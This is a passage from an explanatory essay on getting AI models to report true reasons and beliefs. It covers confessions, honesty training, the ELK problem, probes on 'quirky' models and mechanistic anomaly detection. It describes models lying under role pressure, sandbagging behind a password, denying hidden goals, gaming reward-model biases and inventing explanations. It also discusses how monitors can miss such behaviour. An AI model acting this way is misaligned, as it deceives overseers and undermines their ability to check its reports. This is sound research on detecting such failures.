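In the bottom row, the judge has only the form, the decision and the confession. It can't check "it was the postcode" just by reading it, as it could with "this sentence has 14 words". A more trusting judge wouldn't solve the problem, because if it assumed that nobody would invent an embarrassing reason, the model could earn full marks by blaming the postcode every time. The bank could let the judge rerun the network with another postcode, but then the reward for telling the truth would come from that measurement, and the bank would be training on measured causes again.

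Barak and colleagues ran tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* with a monitor that saw confessions, either instead of the reasoning text or together with it. Some of those tests ask whether a hint or a bias influenced an answer, which is close to asking for the reason behind an output. In many cases a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the reasoning, though in some cases the confessions improved its performance. Barak and colleagues weren't surprised, because confessions are designed to report wrongdoing and a hint may influence an answer without any wrongdoing. They also warn that a model might answer the confession's questions honestly and never mention a problem people didn't know to ask about.

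Confessions might also benefit from privileged access, since the model can draw on the activations from its own answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues hope to test whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's.

Separate rewards remove one reason to expect false reports, because the model no longer loses task reward by telling the truth. They also give a reason to expect true reports when the judge can easily check a fault once the model has named it. The judge can't easily check the postcode fault in the bottom row of the table, even after the model names it.

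### Teaching honesty on other questions

Developers can train a model to be honest where they know the truth and hope that this carries over to cases where nobody can check. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. None of their methods could use examples or labels from the test settings, because developers would have none in the cases that matter most.

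They used five settings in which a version of Claude says false things, and looked for evidence that it knew better:

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | States falsehoods when a prompt gives it a role with a motive to lie | It answers truthfully without that pressure |
| Harm Pressure | Picks the wrong multiple-choice answer when the user seems to intend harm | It picks the right one when the question is neutral |
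| Password Lock | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Denies knowing about an instruction written in code | It follows such instructions |
| Auditing | Denies having the hidden goal of pleasing reward models | It reveals the goal under some unusual prompts |

The first two use the released Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the others, researchers trained the lie or the bad performance into the model.

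To make the training data, Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 harmful instructions that lead Sonnet 3.7 to deceive people. In one, the model plays a car mechanic who has to downplay dangerous faults. In half the training examples, a user asks the model whether it has deceptive goals, and it admits to the instruction. In the other half, the model first deceives the user, for example by misleading a driver about grinding brakes. The user then asks whether its advice was honest, and the model admits that it wasn't. The researchers got the honest answers by telling the same model to be truthful.

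This training raised the average rate of honest answers across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65%. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement wasn't just a result of further training making the models forget how to lie. With the best combination of training and prompting, the honesty rate was near or above 80% in MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. In Password Lock, the model recovered 58% of the performance it had with the password.

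Wang and colleagues also gave the model a separate channel for honest statements, marked by special tags, much as confessions are separate from answers. They trained only this channel to be honest. This worked no better than training the ordinary assistant, and the model still sometimes lied in the channel. Honesty in the channel also spread to the assistant's normal answers. This suggests that what a model learns about one kind of text carries over to other kinds, which is a problem for any method that relies on keeping a channel free of bad incentives.

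Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler check, which worked surprisingly well. They showed the models their own statements in a new context and asked whether the statements contained falsehoods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.82 on average, and honesty training and prompting together raised this to 0.88. So a model that has learned to lie in one situation may still recognize the lie in another. But the researchers made little effort to build models that would defend their lies consistently, and they don't know whether their methods would still work if developers used them as a training reward.

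The Auditing setting comes closest to asking for the reasons behind an output. As in Anthropic's test of autoencoders, the model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the biases of reward models. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes and has learned to make up explanations for doing so. Here, honesty training produced a rate of 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. In one confession, the model listed chocolate in recipes, population figures for countries and a particular way of naming variables in Python. Somebody who had seen only a recipe wouldn't have guessed the Python habit.

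Even so, the model may have recalled these biases from its training documents rather than found them by examining its own computation. The documents described 52 invented biases of reward models, and the model learned to exploit 47 of them. One could check for recall by counting how often its confessions include the other five. A list of general tendencies also doesn't explain any particular output. The model might mention chocolate in its confession and still give a false reason for the chocolate in a given recipe.

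The case for honesty training rests on this observed carry-over, since there is no argument that it has to happen. In the training data, the honest answer is always one the researchers could recognize, because they had written the harmful instruction or could read it in the prompt. A model that reports what it believes fits those examples, and so does one that admits only what an overseer would recognize as deception, so the examples can't distinguish the two, as with the bank's vetted cases. The results show that training favoured honest reports to some extent in settings where the researchers could find out what the model knew.

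The model's beliefs about its own reasons also matter. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, it may have had no better account available, in which case the explanation was false but not a lie. Honesty training can teach a model to reveal what it has been withholding, but an explainer that reasons about lending without reading the loan network has no hidden information to reveal.

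## How much does a counterexample on paper tell us about real training?

Anthropic's honesty training fails by the standard of the ELK report, which takes a single counterexample as enough to reject a method. The counterexample here is a model that admits only what an overseer would recognize as deception, because such a model would fit the training data perfectly. Yet the training nearly doubled the rate of honest answers in settings where the researchers could find out what the model knew. A developer deciding whether to use a method needs to know how much weight to give the counterexample and how much to give the measured improvement.

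Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would select the wrong explainer. They do this partly because they fear that methods could stop working with little warning, but they also have practical reasons. They can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to build one. The models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures that worried them, and once experiments became easy, there might be little time left to act on the results. They also think the worst case could be the easier problem, because simple imaginary cases are quick to work through and a demanding goal rules out most candidates early. And they would find it odd if a method worked on messy real networks but failed on a tidy Bayes net, since nothing about a Bayes net forces an honest explainer to fail.

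That last argument answers the objection that real networks aren't Bayes nets, but not the objection that gradient descent would rarely find the human simulator, even where it could.

Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical alignment work lacks feedback and has only a tenuous connection to real risks. Christiano's group shares many of these concerns, but argues that their game supplies feedback because a player who can't make an idea precise has to give it up. *ELK shaving*, a pseudonymous 2022 post, calls the report an "incredibly narrow slice" of the possible reasoning about the problem, and suggests that people enjoy such puzzles because they can feel they are making progress. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought Christiano's schemes were too complicated to get working before somebody built a disastrous AI.

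Charlie Steiner raised a different objection in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the ELK report. Whether a diamond is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world, so a strong search may find cases where the question has no clear answer. The reply was that existing methods already fail in cases without this ambiguity, though the counterexamples might have flaws that nobody had recognized. Steiner's objection is stronger for explanations of reasons. If debts and postcode contribute equally to a refused loan, a breaker can't call the explanation "debt ratio" definitely wrong, so the breaker needs a case where the debts made no difference.

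A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but a developer may still want a method that works nine times in ten. Christiano and colleagues don't dispute this, and they would use several of their rejected ideas in a practical attempt. The harder disagreement is about whether combining imperfect methods makes failure less likely. Suppose three methods each have a 20% chance of selecting the human simulator. All three fail together 0.8% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail in the same circumstances.

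### One assumption behind most of the counterexamples

There is some reason to expect the methods to fail together. Most of the counterexamples to regularizers assume that simulating a person is far cheaper than translating the main model. Let $H$ be the cost of simulating a person, $T(n)$ the cost of translating a main model of size $n$, and $k$ the factor by which some trick for evading a penalty raises the simulator's cost. Training then favours the simulator when

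$$kH < T(n).$$

Scrambling the simulator raises $k$, and so does adjusting its answers to look consistent. But if $k$ doesn't grow with $n$, and $T(n)$ grows without limit, the penalty still fails for a large enough main model. For example, if $H$ is $10^6$ and a trick makes the simulator use 100 times as much computation, the penalty stops working once $T(n)$, the computation needed for translation, exceeds $10^8$. Christiano and colleagues make this argument explicitly about consistency checks.

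The assumption covers enough cases that whether $T(n)$ keeps growing matters more than any single counterexample. If the main model's concepts stay close to human ones, translation might never become as hard as simulation, and the counterexamples that rely on easy simulation would all fail. The assumption doesn't cover everything, though. For example, the codes that two networks can develop between them are largely a separate problem.

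The evidence from current language models is mixed. Translation looks simple for some facts. A linear probe has about one weight for each activation in a layer, a few thousand in a model with seven billion parameters, and such probes can often distinguish true statements from false ones. But simulation looks simple too, because language models learn to predict people from the same text that teaches them about the world. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt before the model's own answer did. Nobody seems to have measured how complex translation and simulation are for the same questions in the same model. Such a measurement would also be limited to facts that people can label, while the counterexamples concern what a much stronger model represents and people don't.

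No penalty would help if two mechanisms could produce the same output and no efficient procedure could tell which one produced it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers this possibility and compares it to testing whether a number is prime. If no fast test existed, rewarding a network for recognizing primes would be useless, because there would be no such test for gradient descent to find.

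Number theory also has an example of one result with two causes. If $p$ is prime, then $a^p - a$ is divisible by $p$ for every whole number $a$. The number 561 also passes this test for every $a$, even though it equals $3 \times 11 \times 17$. Mathematicians have other fast tests that separate 561 from the primes. If no fast test could separate a real diamond from a good enough fake, training couldn't produce the direct translator, even though it would score perfectly on a perfect dataset. The Center thinks such cases are possible in theory, and discusses four ways that developers might still deal with tampering.

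### Experiments on quirky models

EleutherAI's "quirky" models answer accurately after the name "Alice" and by a faulty rule after "Bob". Researchers can use them to test what a probe learns from easy questions in a real network. The first results, in 2023, were encouraging. According to Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, probes recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder.

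A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere had meanwhile tried to make probes more reliable by adding requirements that true beliefs ought to meet. This put a simple version of the ELK report's consistency checks into practice. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, had looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, but its performance varied a lot between runs. The new method, VINC-S, gives each statement a score by multiplying its activations by a list of weights $w$, and combines four criteria for choosing $w$:

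- **Variance:** scores should differ widely between statements.
- **Invariance:** paraphrases of a statement should get similar scores.
- **Negative covariance:** a statement and its negation should get opposite scores.
- **Supervision:** true and false statements should get different scores on a set of labeled examples.

Each criterion becomes a matrix, and VINC-S picks the $w$ of length 1 that maximizes

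$$w^{T}\left(\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right)w,$$

where the Greek letters set how much each criterion counts. The best $w$ is the matrix's dominant eigenvector, which a computer can find directly, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run.

Like Mallen and colleagues, the researchers tested the probes on hard questions after "Bob". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages over all layers.

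| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Supervision alone | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation only | 0.611 |

The averages are low partly because they include layers nobody would choose. At the earliest layer that passed Mallen and colleagues' 95% rule, nearly every setting worked well as long as the variance criterion had full weight. Over all layers, requiring opposite scores for negations made the probes worse, and paraphrases helped slightly, if at all. The team calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". They also caution that they recorded activations at the answer, where fine-tuning had not taught the models to behave in the quirky way.

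The weak results may be due to Bob being consistent too. If his rule labels a statement true, it may well label the negation false and a paraphrase true, so the criteria don't separate his judgments from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expected consistency checks to have this weakness. But the models are too small and artificial to show that no better check exists.

Results about facts carry over only partly to reasons. A probe that recovers the right sum after "Bob" shows that the network still represents it, but doesn't show why the model wrote something else. If probes had failed to recover facts, that would have been a bad sign for recovering reasons. Their success is weaker evidence, because a network has to represent the facts it needs but not its own reasons. A closer test would be to try to tell from the activations whether Alice's or Bob's method produced an answer.

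### Detecting an unusual reason without naming it

That test is an example of *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Christiano proposed in 2022. The first step in the Alignment Research Center's outline is to find the normal reason for some regularity in trusted data, such as the camera continuing to show a diamond. The second is to check, for each new input, whether that reason still accounts for what happens. The detector only has to classify the input as normal or unusual. It writes no explanation, so it can't be rewarded for writing a convincing one.

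Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Center, describes the procedure in more detail in his talk *Heuristic Arguments*. The procedure searches for a formal argument that explains why a model does so well on the trusted data. The argument uses certain features of the activations, such as the product of three activations. When the model does well on a new input, the detector tries to predict its reward from those features alone. The model is behaving as usual if the features are enough to predict the reward; otherwise it is doing well for some other reason, and the detector flags the case.

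For example, the loan network refuses any of the four applicants from earlier whose debt and postcode points total more than 10. Suppose that in the bank's trusted data, debts caused every refusal and the postcode contributed an average of 3 points. The explanation is then that the network refuses people when their debt points plus 3 total more than 10.

| Applicant | Debt points | Postcode points | Explanation predicts | Network's decision | Flagged? |
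|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| B | 6 | 6 | Approve | Refuse | Yes |
| C | 12 | 12 | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| D | 3 | 12 | Approve | Refuse | Yes |

The bank learns that something other than debts mattered for B and D. It can't put that in a letter to either applicant, but it knows which applications to rerun. Catching B is useful because the explanation "debt ratio" would pass a simple rerun.

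The method's success depends on the trusted data. The bank's vetted cases included 20 refusals caused by postcodes, so an explanation of those cases would have to use the postcode as well, and D would look normal. The method finds departures from past behaviour, so it would miss a bad reason that was there from the start.

Harmless changes cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If the bank starts lending to self-employed people and the network has to estimate their debts from other entries on the form, a detector might flag all their applications, even though debts still decided the outcome. Somebody has to define what counts as the same reason, so that the detector can tell a real diamond from a picture of one without raising an alarm whenever the vault gets a new camera.

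The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, divided the work into defining an explanation mathematically, finding explanations that are specific enough, and checking whether a given case is due to a given explanation. The Center expected significant progress on the first and third within six months and saw the second as the main technical risk. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, about a paper on the first part. The paper is an attempt to formalize the arguments mathematicians use before they have a proof, in which they treat two quantities as unrelated until they find a connection.

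Other researchers have tested cruder detectors on quirky models without waiting for a mathematical definition. Longterm Wiki gives an AUROC of 0.95 for anomaly detection in the original study. That is a high score, but how far a flag can be trusted also depends on how common the anomalies are. Suppose the bank runs a detector this good on its 1,000 refusals, 100 of which were caused by postcodes, and the scores for normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 90 of the 100, the detector must also flag about 133 ordinary refusals. The bank would still save work by rerunning 223 applications instead of 1,000, but it couldn't treat a flag as proof.

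*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked on every task. The detectors flag inputs whose internal features differ substantially from those in training, which is a rough substitute for checking an explanation. But the difference could be trivial. A detector that has seen only prompts with "Alice" might flag any new name, so a fair test needs prompts where the name is new but the model answers accurately.

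### What the Alignment Research Center expected, and where it is now

In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook. He and his colleagues had first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their regularizers seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. They thought that if there was one, nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

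Nobody has announced a solution since. Longterm Wiki reports that the Center's contest paid out $274,000, while prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 for better answers went unclaimed. The turn to anomaly detection in late 2022 replaced one unsolved problem with another, though it was arguably the change of picture Christiano had in mind.

In 2025 the Center changed direction again. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* concerns estimates of a network's average output,

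$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[M_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $M$ is the network's architecture, $\theta$ its weights and $x$ a random input. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and take the average. The Center instead wants to work the answer out from the weights, with the help of an explanation of the network's structure. Jacob Hilton, who also works there, describes the underlying conjecture in his talk *Low probability estimation*: anything that random sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the structure can estimate at least as well.

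This would matter most for rare failures. If a network does something terrible on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. With this approach, an explanation only has to make the estimate more accurate. Nobody has to find it convincing or even be able to read it.

So far the best results are for networks much simpler than language models. Mike Winer's 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an algorithm that beats sampling for basic networks with inputs drawn from a bell curve, when performance is averaged over possible settings of the weights. Trained networks have structure that such an average ignores. The Center plans to track that structure as training adds it, because in the worst case a finished network could be too scrambled to analyze. So the worst-case standard still shapes the Center's research,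 even though it has moved away from training an explainer.

Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". Winer, speaking only for himself, says the hope makes sense in English but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at the Center can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. A researcher who had returned to the Center was more positive about the wider agenda. Commenting on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of that agenda, the researcher wrote that most of its questions had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier.

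Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His 50% estimate from 2021 was for a different claim, that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at all. The new plan relies on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

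In the same post, Christiano also guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. This estimate is more relevant to the dispute over worst cases than the other one, because it shows that even the best-known advocate of the worst-case standard thinks these methods will more likely hold up until then, although developers could still apply them badly. He now believes most alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods.

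But he also expects the failures of existing methods to be highly correlated. In the earlier example with three methods, that puts the chance of all three failing closer to 20% than to 0.8%, and adding a fourth method of the same kind would barely lower it. He doubts that watching the methods fail would teach researchers how to replace them, so he wants some researchers to start on a replacement now. If the Center's own bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.
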